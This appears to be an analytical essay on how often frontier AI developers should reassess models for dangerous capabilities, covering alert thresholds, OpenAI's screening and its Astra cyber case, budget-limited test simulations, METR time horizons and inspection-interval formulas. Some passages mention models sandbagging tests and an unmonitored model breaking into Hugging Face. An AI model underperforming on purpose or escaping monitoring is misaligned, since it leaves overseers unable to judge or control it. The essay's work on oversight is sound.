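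Developers need a safety buffer because they test only at intervals, and they state it in either effective compute or months. Test scores alone would be less useful, since a developer can't tell from a ten-point gap when to test again. It can compare a gap in effective compute with its training plans, and one in months with its calendar.

A 6x buffer lasts about six months when growth is 35x a year, but less than five months when it is 100x. If progress speeds up, a six-month buffer still lasts six months only if the developer lowers the alarm level to match the faster growth.

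### The alert threshold as a feedback rule

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one to warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, says the company may test more often or adjust the alert "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate".

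The company doesn't publish a formula for this, but the simplest version has three steps. The operator measures how fast scores are rising, projects the score forward to the end of the next assessment, and compares the result with the critical level. Let T be the score that corresponds to the critical level, r the growth in points per month, n the months until the next assessment starts, and d the months it takes to finish. The alert threshold is then

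**A = T − r(n + d)**

and the alarm goes off when the current score is at or above A.

Suppose T is 80, assessments start every three months and take one month each, and a model scored 44 in January.

| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 65 |
| Growth since the last test, per month | 2 | 5 |
| Gap to the critical level | 30 | 15 |
| Expected growth over the next four months | 8 | 20 |
| Alert threshold | 72 | 60 |
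| Alarm | No | Yes |

If the operator had kept April's alert threshold of 72, a score of 65 in July would have raised no alarm. Yet at 5 points a month, the model would reach the critical level of 80 in October, just as the next assessment began. The operator can respond by lowering the alert threshold to 60, which sets off the alarm at once, or by testing sooner. The next assessment would have to start within two months to finish before the model is due to reach the critical level.

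This calculation needs a graded score. A pass-or-fail test gives no growth rate until the result changes, and by then the warning may be too late. Shah and colleagues favor tests that capture gradual improvement, for instance by counting the milestones a model reaches in a long task.

Random error in the scores can easily make the projection inaccurate. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, a four-month projection from two scores taken three months apart has a standard error of about 8 points. To keep the chance of missing a crossing near 5%, the operator would have to lower the alert threshold by another 13 points. More frequent testing doesn't necessarily reduce this error. With monthly tests, a two-month projection from the last two scores has a standard error of about 11 points, because random error makes up more of the difference between them. The operator should therefore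 estimate growth from a longer series of scores.

A longer series makes the rule slower to detect acceleration, which is already its main weakness. In April, the projected score for July was 56, but the model reached 65. The error did not matter because the gap to the critical level was large. If the critical level had been 60, the rule would still have raised no alarm in April, and at 5 points a month the model would have crossed that level in June. The results of the July assessment would have shown this only in August, two months after the crossing.

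Google DeepMind can also raise the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. This sensibly reduces false alarms when a test proves too easy, but it also lets a company under commercial pressure dismiss an inconvenient alert. Staff could guard against this by recording the new estimate of growth, or of distance from the critical level, that justified the change.

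A bigger problem is that version 3.1 doesn't specify n. The alert threshold is supposed to cover growth until the next full assessment, but the company hasn't committed to a date for it. Outsiders therefore can't work out whether the buffer is large enough, even if they know how fast the models are improving.

### When Google DeepMind assesses a model again

Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for small, low-risk releases. It carries out another for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and the company also believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk.

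To check this, staff typically compare versions after each round of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. They look at the model's size, origins, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the dangerous-capability tests.

The comparison is with the last version that had a full assessment, not with the version just before. This matters for a system that changes in small steps, because a check against only the previous version could miss the entire cumulative gain. If each update improves performance by 0.3%, a hundred updates compound to a 35% improvement. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, that would take three weeks.

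Like Anthropic's 4x trigger, the scheme could miss an agent that learns through memory, because such an agent doesn't go through post-training. Google DeepMind monitors models after release and uses what it learns, but the framework doesn't set a level of change in an agent's memory that would require new tests.

For automated AI research, the company can also use the speed of its own progress as evidence. It doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into using its models for such research than it does itself, so its internal experience is a fair guide to what outsiders can do with them. But this evidence comes late, since one of the company's critical levels applies only once a model "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially.

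### OpenAI's cheap and expensive tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, where a model could significantly increase existing risks, and a Critical threshold, where it could create a new kind of threat. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

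OpenAI starts with what it calls scalable evaluations, automated tests that approximate a dangerous capability. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive, which may include attempts by experts to draw out the capability, laboratory studies, or tests by outside organizations.

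A high score on the automated tests doesn't prove that a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written mainly to meet legal duties, that some tests can help rule out a crossing but can't establish one. The easy cybersecurity test described by Mougan and colleagues works the same way.

OpenAI adopted the two stages because its releases were becoming more frequent. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A trigger based on training compute could miss an improvement made without such a run, and experts can't investigate every release in depth.

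### What screening saves and what it misses

A hypothetical company releases 50 updates a year, each with a 2% chance of having crossed a threshold. That makes one expected crossing a year. A deep dive costs $1 million and detects a crossing with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example of a full assessment. An automated screen costs $20,000 per update, catches 90% of crossings, and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other updates.

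The screen sends an update to the experts with probability

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116

which comes to 5.8 deep dives a year. With the screening itself, the total cost is $6.8 million, compared with $50 million for a deep dive on every update. The company pays for this saving with missed crossings. Overall sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, down from 80%.

The company can set the indicative threshold higher or lower. The figures below assume that a higher threshold catches 70% of crossings with 3% false alarms, and that a lower one catches 98% with 30% false alarms.

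| Screen | Deep dives per year | Total cost per year | Overall sensitivity | Cost of each additional crossing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.2 | $3.2M | 56% | $5.7M |
| Medium | 5.8 | $6.8M | 72% | $23M |
| Lenient | 15.7 | $16.7M | 78.4% | $154M |
| None: deep dive every time | 50 | $50M | 80% | $2.1B |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with no testing. If finding a crossing averts a loss of $20 million, as in the earlier example with ten weeks to the next assessment, the strict screen is the best choice. If it averts a loss of $100 million, the medium screen is best. Removing the screen makes sense only if finding a crossing is worth more than about $2.1 billion, which it might be for a threshold meant to prevent mass deaths.

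Experts can't find a threshold crossing in an update that the screen doesn't pass on to them. With the medium screen, perfect deep dives would raise overall sensitivity only from 72% to 90%. With the strict screen, they would raise it to 70%, which is still below the 72% that the medium screen achieves with imperfect experts. A company that already has good experts may therefore gain more by improving its automated tests.

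Screening every new version gives developers another chance to catch a crossing they missed. Two rounds of the medium screen would catch 99% of crossings if their errors were independent. But if the test lacks the relevant task, or the model deliberately underperforms, the second round will probably miss the crossing for the same reason as the first. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and says it would respond with better elicitation or a conservative upper estimate of the model's true score.

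An earlier filter in the framework limits coverage to new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. These include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and updates with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. A fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless someone has reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. If this judgment wrongly excludes 5% of crossings, overall sensitivity in the example falls from 72% to about 68%.

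OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, though it doesn't give an interval. In the example, these would be an expensive way to measure how many crossings the screen misses. Only about one in 440 updates that pass the medium screen has crossed a threshold, so the company would spend roughly $440 million on deep dives to examine one such case. It would be cheaper to run the screen on models already known to have crossed a threshold and count how many it catches.

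### The Astra case

OpenAI followed a similar sequence when it assessed its Astra model. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

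The investigation continued for 25 more days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that the model did meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that OpenAI has in the past treated models as having crossed a threshold, and added safeguards, when it couldn't rule that out. If it did so every time, the safeguards would stay on after an inconclusive deep dive, and overall sensitivity in the example would come closer to the screen's 90%. OpenAI would also have to apply temporary safeguards after each of the 4.9 false alarms a year.

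The case also exposed a limit of the automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Once scores reach the maximum, the test can't help decide which later models need an expert investigation. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

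OpenAI announced on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. Its *Safety* news page listed no new version as of November 9.

### Should testing depend on noticing a change?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, including how clearly each company specifies how often it tests. Anthropic scored 100% on this criterion because it gave intervals in both time and compute. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven companies scored 10% or less, including Google DeepMind, whose abandoned 2024 rule closely resembled Naver's.

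Stelling and colleagues argue that testing shouldn't depend on a company noticing a jump in capability, partly because the company may need the test to notice the jump. The automated checks at Google DeepMind and OpenAI reduce this problem, but only for capabilities the checks measure and updates that staff decide to check.

A company can also misjudge what needs watching. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This was a failure of monitoring rather than reassessment, but a testing rule that relies on the company's expectations can fail for the same reason.

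Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had published a commitment, not on whether the commitment was adequate or the company kept it. Anthropic's 100% was for the version with a six-month interval, which would have been too long for its original 6x buffer. Anthropic has since dropped the compute trigger, and Google DeepMind has added detail about how it checks updated models.

Companies have good reason to keep the timing of tests flexible. In the April example, the model was 15 months from the critical level at its measured rate of growth, so a full assessment every three months would probably have changed nothing, yet the same interval can be too long by July. Anthropic found that a strict deadline led staff to rush their tests, and OpenAI's response to Astra shows that a company can act within days without a scheduled test. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion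 may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, though it makes the companies' promises hard for outsiders to check.

Google DeepMind could keep moving its alert thresholds and still publish the growth rate it assumes, the remaining gap to the capability threshold and the latest date for the next assessment. OpenAI could publish how often its automated tests catch models already known to be dangerous. Either company could then change its triggers when the evidence changed, and outsiders could see whether they had become more or less sensitive.

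## Simulations of late detection when test budgets are limited

A trigger can only start an assessment. Whether the assessment finds that a system has crossed a capability threshold depends on its tests, and tests for severe dangers are expensive to build. Two papers from Teesside University model what happens when the money for these tests runs short. The 2024 paper gives a formula for the chance of missing a crossing altogether, and the 2025 paper simulates five years of testing on a limited budget.

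### What an assessment costs

In 2024, METR published a protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm on its own. METR designed it for a small team with a few million dollars and around a month. More recent figures cover only parts of an assessment, but they suggest that running the tests often costs less than the rest of the work.

According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run, but a single pass through the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829 with a leading model. Cost also depends on how testers set up the agent, and one comparison found a 33-fold difference on identical tasks.

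Repeated runs are worth paying for when success is rare. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* reports that a leading model solved one cybersecurity challenge in 1.7% of runs, at $3.81 a run. Six runs would have only a 10% chance of producing at least one success. For a 95% chance, a tester needs about 175 runs, which cost roughly $670. A tester who limits repeats to save money may therefore miss a capability that would cost an attacker an average of $224 per success.

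Expert time costs more. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, so it has to pay people to attempt its tasks. In episode 47 of AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein estimated that this cost tens of thousands of dollars, possibly low hundreds of thousands, for its main set of tasks. He said that creating the tasks was harder and more expensive, and that timing people on tasks of weeks or months would get "pretty expensive". At a hypothetical $100 an hour, three attempts at each of ten 300-hour tasks would cost $900,000.

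Testing also takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation of about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should take about a day, but breakdowns, faulty tasks and human checks of suspicious successes stretch the process to at least one or two weeks. If a company expects to earn $10 million a week from a new model, a two-week delay could cost it $20 million, far more than the tests themselves would cost. An operator reassessing a system already in use avoids that loss unless it freezes updates or withdraws the system during the test.

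Spending more on testing doesn't guarantee a clear answer. METR had a high level of access to Anthropic for its October study of AI research there, but much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

A reassessment can be much cheaper than a first assessment because the tasks and the human completion times already exist. The saving ends when the tasks become too easy for the system and the operator has to pay for harder ones.

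### The chance of missing a crossing

In their 2024 model, Bova and colleagues measure danger on a single scale, y. The tests' sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which they detect a danger at level y. Sensitivity can be high on one part of the scale, where the testers have many good tests, and low on another. The testers estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Since the model has no false positives, this estimate can be too low but never too high.

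Suppose the capability threshold is at level h and the system eventually reaches level m. The chance that the testers never notice the crossing is

**exp(−∫ₕᵐ r(y) dy)**

The integral is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the highest level the system reaches. The formula comes from dividing this range into thin slices. In a slice of width dy, the tests detect the danger with probability r(y)dy and fail with probability 1 − r(y)dy. The testers miss the crossing only if the tests fail in every slice, so the chance of a miss is the product of these failure probabilities. As the slices get thinner, the product approaches the exponential above.

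When r is constant, the chance of a miss is exp(−r(m − h)). Doubling the sensitivity squares this chance, so a 30% chance of a miss becomes 9%.

In their illustrations, Bova and colleagues set the threshold at level 5 on a scale that ends at 10, and danger rises by one level per time step. They compare two testing schemes, one four times as sensitive as the other. When tests are spread evenly along the whole scale, the stronger scheme has an expected detection lag of 0.5 steps. The weaker scheme has an expected lag of 1.5 steps and misses just under 10% of crossings.

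Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these results. The weaker scheme misses exp(−0.5 × 5), or 8%, of crossings, and the stronger one misses almost none. The average wait for a detection is 1/r, which is 0.5 steps for the stronger scheme and 2 for the weaker. The weaker scheme's average lag is 1.55 steps, below 2, because it excludes crossings that the testers never find.

The authors then lower sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, as if testers had run out of money for harder tests. They also try the reverse, with little testing below level 6 and much more above. The table below uses the same sensitivities, and its last column shows the average time a crossing goes unnoticed before the system reaches level 10, counting a miss as five steps.

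| Testing scheme | Crossings missed | Lag when detected | Time unnoticed, including misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, uniform | Under 0.01% | 0.50 steps | 0.50 steps |
| Weak, uniform | 8% | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Strong, thin above level 6 | 9% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Weak, thin above level 6 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.79 |
| Strong, thin below level 6 | 0.03% | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Weak, thin below level 6 | 12% | 2.17 | 2.52 |

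When testing becomes sparser above level 6, the weaker scheme's average detection lag falls from 1.55 to 1.27 steps because many late detections become misses and drop out of the average. With misses included, the time that crossings go unnoticed rises from 1.8 to 2.8 steps. An operator that judges its testing only by how late it found past crossings could therefore conclude that the testing had improved when it had got worse.

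### Why tests just past the threshold matter

A system can pass a test for a danger below the threshold without having crossed it, and it will fail a test for a danger above its present level. Only tests between the threshold and the present level can detect the crossing, and that range is narrow soon after the crossing. Testers have an 86% chance of detecting the crossing by the time the system is one level past the threshold if the sensitivity just above the threshold is 2, but under 10% if it is 0.1.

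The same formula gives the size of the safety buffer needed. If the alarm level is B levels below the threshold, the chance that the alarm goes off before the crossing is 1 − exp(−rB). For a 95% chance, B must be about 3/r, which is 1.5 levels for the stronger scheme and 6 for the weaker. The threshold is only 5 levels up the scale, so no buffer would be large enough to give the weaker scheme a 95% chance.

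Bova and colleagues point out that if testers spend the whole budget on tests around the threshold, they will not see the danger rising towards it, so the developer and government might not have safeguards ready. They recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the system's present level and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn against starting late, which competition encourages, because testers then have less time to build the tests and less evidence about how fast danger is growing. In one of their simulations, early spending keeps the estimates accurate for a while, but investment in new tests then stops and the estimates fall far behind just after the system passes the threshold.

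The model assumes that an old test gives the same result each time, so rerunning it on an unchanged system adds no information. New information comes only from new tests or from growth that brings existing tests within the system's reach. The trigger affects how soon testers notice that growth. The lags in the table are for testers who notice a success as soon as it becomes possible, and assessing only once per step adds about half a step on average. Halving the interval would save a quarter of a step, while replacing the weak uniform scheme with the strong one would save more than a whole step. Which is the better use of a test budget depends on their costs, which the model doesn't include.

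### Five years on a limited budget

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) added costs. Its simulation starts from the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. This is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In that paper's data, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Bova projected this trend from 2025 to 2030 at three-month intervals and assumed that a model's success rate falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer.

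In the same data, the estimated cost of running a model on a task typically doubled each time the time a human needed for the task doubled. Bova defined a full evaluation as one that runs from tasks the model completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time, with equal numbers of tasks for each doubling in length. When the budget could not cover a full evaluation, the simulated testers dropped the hardest tasks first.

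Suppose a model has a time horizon of 8 hours and a full evaluation would cover tasks from 1 to 64 hours.

| Share of the full budget | Longest task the testers can afford |
|---|---|
| 100% | 64 hours |
| 50% | 32.5 hours |
| 10% | 7.3 hours |
| 1% | 1.6 hours |

The last doubling, from 32 to 64 hours, takes up about half the budget. A 50% cut therefore removes only the hardest tasks, but a 90% cut removes every task the model is more likely to fail than complete.

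Bova compared two ways of estimating ability from the results. One was a weighted benchmark score, which extends the usual share of tasks solved by giving harder tasks more weight. The other fitted a logistic curve to the results and used it to estimate the time horizon. The capability threshold was a horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or 291 hours, which is about seven 40-hour weeks of work. A model at this threshold would get a weighted score of roughly 62.5.

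The weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. Under larger cuts, it detected the crossing late and became increasingly likely to miss it entirely. The fitted curve detected the crossing at about the right time even under large cuts.

The weighted score fails because a model earns no points for tasks the testers dropped. The fitted curve can estimate performance on those tasks from results on the easier ones. In the example above, 90% success on one-hour tasks implies a horizon of 8 hours, even if the testers never run an 8-hour task.

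But that estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the measured success rate on one-hour tasks is 95% instead of 90%, the implied horizon is 16 hours. If success falls half as fast with each doubling of task length as the testers assume, a 90% success rate implies a horizon of 64 hours. Bova's simulation generated its artificial results from the same kind of curve that the better method fitted, so that method's curve was certain to have the right shape. Bova also gave every simulated model the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied considerably.

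### When METR ran short of hard tasks

METR's experience provides a real-world check on the fitted curve. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the new set still contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't complete.

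The next models soon reached the benchmark's limit. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was so wide because the model had nearly saturated the benchmark. Nobody could have told from this result whether the model had crossed a 40-hour threshold. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and Bova's threshold is 18 times that long.

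So the fitted curve has an advantage over the weighted score, but a smaller one than the simulation suggests. It still gives an estimate when the hard tasks run out, though the estimate is imprecise. An operator can therefore act on the upper end of the interval instead of the best estimate. With a 40-hour threshold, Opus 4.6 would then have triggered the alarm. However, this approach causes more false alarms as the tests get weaker.

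The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

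### A faster trend and a shrinking budget

The seven-month doubling time is out of date. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, or doubled about every three and a half months. Starting from the roughly 50 minutes that Kwa and colleagues measured in early 2025, a model would reach Bova's threshold around the start of 2030 on the old trend and in the summer of 2027 on the faster one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* similarly projects that models will complete month-long tasks by mid-2027.

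Faster progress also makes a fixed budget inadequate sooner. If the cost of a full evaluation doubles each time the time horizon doubles, it rises 3.3-fold a year on the old trend and nearly 11-fold on the new one. After a year, a budget that pays for a full evaluation today would cover 30% of one at the old rate and 9% at the new rate. An operator that keeps to its testing schedule could still lose most of its ability to detect a threshold crossing.

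Cheaper computing could offset some of this, but how much is hard to estimate. When Toby Ord asked METR what its benchmark runs cost so that he could compare models over time, METR replied that the comparison wasn't so simple. Measured ability also depends on how much testers spend on each task. METR (2026) notes that evaluators commonly report the score at the point where more spending stops helping much, but that the score may never level off. Bova's testers save money only by dropping tasks. Real testers might also give the model less computing time on each task, which could lower the success rates used to fit the curve.

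### False alarms and dangers that need several skills

Neither simulation includes false positives in individual tests, although Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real tests can produce them. False positives are a particular problem for an estimate based on the highest danger detected, because one is enough to raise it. If an assessment includes 50 independent tests above the system's true level, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a success, the chance of at least one false positive is 39%. Adding tests just past the threshold makes an assessment more sensitive but also more likely to report a crossing that hasn't happened. Testers can check each success by hand, as METR does when it suspects that a model has exploited a flaw in the scoring, but this takes expert time.

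The assumption of a single scale is also doubtful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November, which include new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Models continued to improve rapidly on coding but did worse on work that needs judgment. Models also designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

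A danger that requires several skills arises only when a system has all of them. Tests of the system's strongest skill will give a warning too early, and tests that leave out the last missing skill can't show when the system acquires it. In the AXRP interview, Rein accepted a similar concern about using time horizons to predict when AI could improve itself. He hoped that a diverse set of tasks would cover enough of the necessary skills, but METR had not yet checked whether its results predicted performance on a systematically different set of tasks.

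Even on software tasks, the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. If a budget cut leaves mostly tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range, the results reveal little about how quickly success falls on longer tasks.

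The 2024 model is also hard to apply to a real company for a more basic reason. Bova and colleagues considered published tests by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organization, and concluded that they couldn't readily convert the results into values of r(y). An operator could get a rough value by testing models already known to be past the threshold, but only if it has such models.

Neither paper puts a cost on harm, so neither can establish how much testing is enough or how sensitive a trigger should be. Suppose an unnoticed crossing costs $100 million a year, as in the earlier hypothetical, and each step in the 2024 model lasts three months. Each step of delay then costs $25 million. With the weaker scheme, letting tests thin out above level 6 leaves a crossing unnoticed for 0.95 steps longer on average, which costs about $24 million. If the chance of a crossing is 10%, the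 operator should be willing to pay up to $2.4 million to keep those tests going, and more if the harm grows as the system moves further past the threshold.

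## The reliability formula for how often to check for hidden failures

The operator of a changing AI system faces a similar choice to an engineer who maintains a hospital's standby generator. The generator can fail while idle, and nobody will know until somebody tests it or the mains power goes off. Tests cost money, but long gaps between them may leave the hospital relying on a machine that doesn't work. Armed forces have the same problem with stored missiles. In *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, Kamins (1960) looked for the interval that gives a defense system the most readiness for its cost. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan (1963) published a more general solution in *Optimum Checking Procedures*. Their solution assigns a cost to the time a failure stays hidden, which neither of the Teesside simulations did.

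### Deriving the interval

For an AI system, the failure is a crossing and the check is a full assessment. The simplest version of the formula needs three quantities:

- r is the crossing rate. At 0.5 a year, the average wait for a crossing is two years.
- c is the cost of one assessment.
- h is the cost of the harm done in each year that a crossing goes unnoticed.

We assume for now that r is constant, and that an assessment takes no time and never misses a crossing. The operator runs one every T years.

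The probability of a crossing in any one interval is 1 − exp(−rT). On average, the operator therefore runs 1/(1 − exp(−rT)) assessments, including the one that finds the crossing. Each costs c and comes T years after the one before. The crossing itself happens after 1/r years on average, and harm builds up only from then on. The expected cost until detection is

**(c + hT)/(1 − exp(−rT)) − h/r**

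*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* (2005), gives the same expression with one more term for replacing the failed equipment. The cost is lowest when

exp(rT) − 1 − rT = rc/h

If T is short compared with the average wait for a crossing, the left side is close to (rT)²/2, and the best interval is

**T ≈ √(2c/(rh))**

A rougher argument gives the same answer. Assessments cost c/T a year. Crossings happen at rate r, and each goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so the harm averages rhT/2 a year. As T grows, the assessment cost falls and the harm rises, and their sum is lowest where they are equal. Businesses use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock, with the cost of placing an order in place of c and the cost of storage in place of h.

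Suppose, as before, that an assessment costs $1 million and an unnoticed crossing costs $100 million a year. With r at 0.5 a year, the best interval is about 0.2 years, or 2.4 months.

| Interval | Average detection lag | Cost of assessments | Cost of harm | Total until detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 months | $24.5M | $4.2M | $28.7M |
| 2.4 months | 1.2 months | $10.5M | $10.2M | $20.7M |
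| 3 months | 1.5 months | $8.5M | $12.8M | $21.3M |
| 6 months | 3.1 months | $4.5M | $26.0M | $30.6M |
| 12 months | 6.5 months | $2.5M | $54.1M | $56.7M |

The earlier example of a single decision assumed a lower rate, with a 2% chance of a crossing in ten weeks, or about 0.1 crossings a year. At that rate, the best interval between checks is 5.4 months.

### Errors in the harm estimate

The harm rate is the hardest of the three to estimate, but the best interval shrinks only in proportion to its square root. If the true figure is $10 billion a year, a hundred times the estimate, the best interval falls tenfold, from 2.4 months to about a week. At the old interval, harm would cost a hundred times as much as testing. Testing ten times as often divides the cost of harm by ten and multiplies the cost of testing by ten, which makes the two equal again.

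Small errors in the interval also add little to the total cost. An interval that is wrong by a factor of k, in either direction, multiplies the total cost by about (k + 1/k)/2, so one that is twice or half the best length costs about 25% more. Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected*, gives an example of a machine that earns $1,000 a day and has a 1% chance of failing each day. Inspecting it every 4.66 days gives the highest profit, $906 a day. Inspecting it every 10 days still gives $894, and inspecting it daily gives $845.

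Large errors in h are expensive. If harm costs $10 billion a year and the operator keeps testing every 2.4 months, the expected cost until detection is about $1 billion, compared with $200 million for weekly tests. A hundredfold error in h therefore makes the outcome five times as expensive, even though it changes the interval only tenfold.

The square-root rule becomes inaccurate when the best interval is about as long as the average wait for a failure. *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005) works through a version of Baker's problem in which the best interval is twice the average wait, but the rule gives 1.09 times the average wait. That happens only when inspections are very expensive compared with the loss they prevent. An operator in that position can solve the exact equation instead.

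### When an assessment can miss a crossing

Suppose each assessment detects an existing crossing with probability b, and each miss is independent of the others. The first assessment after a crossing comes half an interval later on average. Before the one that succeeds, there are (1 − b)/b failures on average, and each adds a full interval. The average lag is therefore

T/2 + T(1 − b)/b = **T(1/b − 1/2)**

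and the best interval becomes √(2c/(rh)) × √(b/(2 − b)).

| Chance of detection (b) | Best interval | Average lag at that interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 0.8 | 2.0 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 months | 2.1 months |
| 0.2 | 0.8 months | 3.6 months |

An operator with weaker tests should run them more often, but will still find threshold crossings later than one with stronger tests. Improving b from 0.5 to 0.8 saves about $5 million a year in testing costs and harm, even when the operator uses the best interval for each value. That is roughly the most it should pay each year for the better elicitation.

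False positives, by contrast, lengthen the best interval because they add to the cost of each assessment before a crossing. With the earlier 5% chance of a $5 million mistake, that cost rises to $1.25 million and the best interval goes from 2.4 to 2.7 months.

Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante, in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*, examine both errors together. They point out that a maintenance team that keeps missing failures may respond by inspecting more often, which produces more false positives. If false positives are common or expensive enough, the best policy is not to inspect. In one of their examples, each inspection misses 90% of failures, and the cheapest policy is to replace the part at intervals of one-twentieth of its average life, whatever the inspection finds. For AI, the equivalent is to switch on safeguards without an assessment.

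### When misses share a cause

Assuming that tests miss faults independently is optimistic, because a test may miss the same faults every time. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a shutdown valve in an industrial plant that develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.016 a year. A full test requires shutting down the plant, which happens only every four years. A partial test, which moves the valve slightly without stopping the plant, can find a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid. These faults account for 0.009 of the 0.016.

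With full tests alone, the chance that the valve fails when the plant needs it averages 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would reduce it only to 1.4%, because faults that the partial test can't detect can still go unnoticed for up to four years, until the next full test.

Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that engineers use "coverage" in two senses. A coverage of 50% can mean that each test has an even chance of finding any fault, or that every test finds the same half of the kinds of fault and misses the rest. After four tests, an operator has missed 1 in 16 faults in the first case and half of them in the second.

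Either can be true of an AI assessment, depending on why it failed. If a model succeeds at a task only occasionally, another set of runs may well produce a success even if the last set didn't. Repetition won't help if the testers use the same weak prompts each time, leave out the relevant task, or face a model that deliberately underperforms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists cheap ways to infer rare or suppressed capabilities as a research need, because these capabilities may be hard to bring out in laboratory tests.

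An operator can estimate coverage using the method Rausand and Lundteigen describe for valves. The operator lists the kinds of fault, weights each by how common it is, and judges whether the test could reveal it and whether the result is trustworthy. For an AI system, the list might separate abilities that appear with a simple prompt from those that need special tools or further training.

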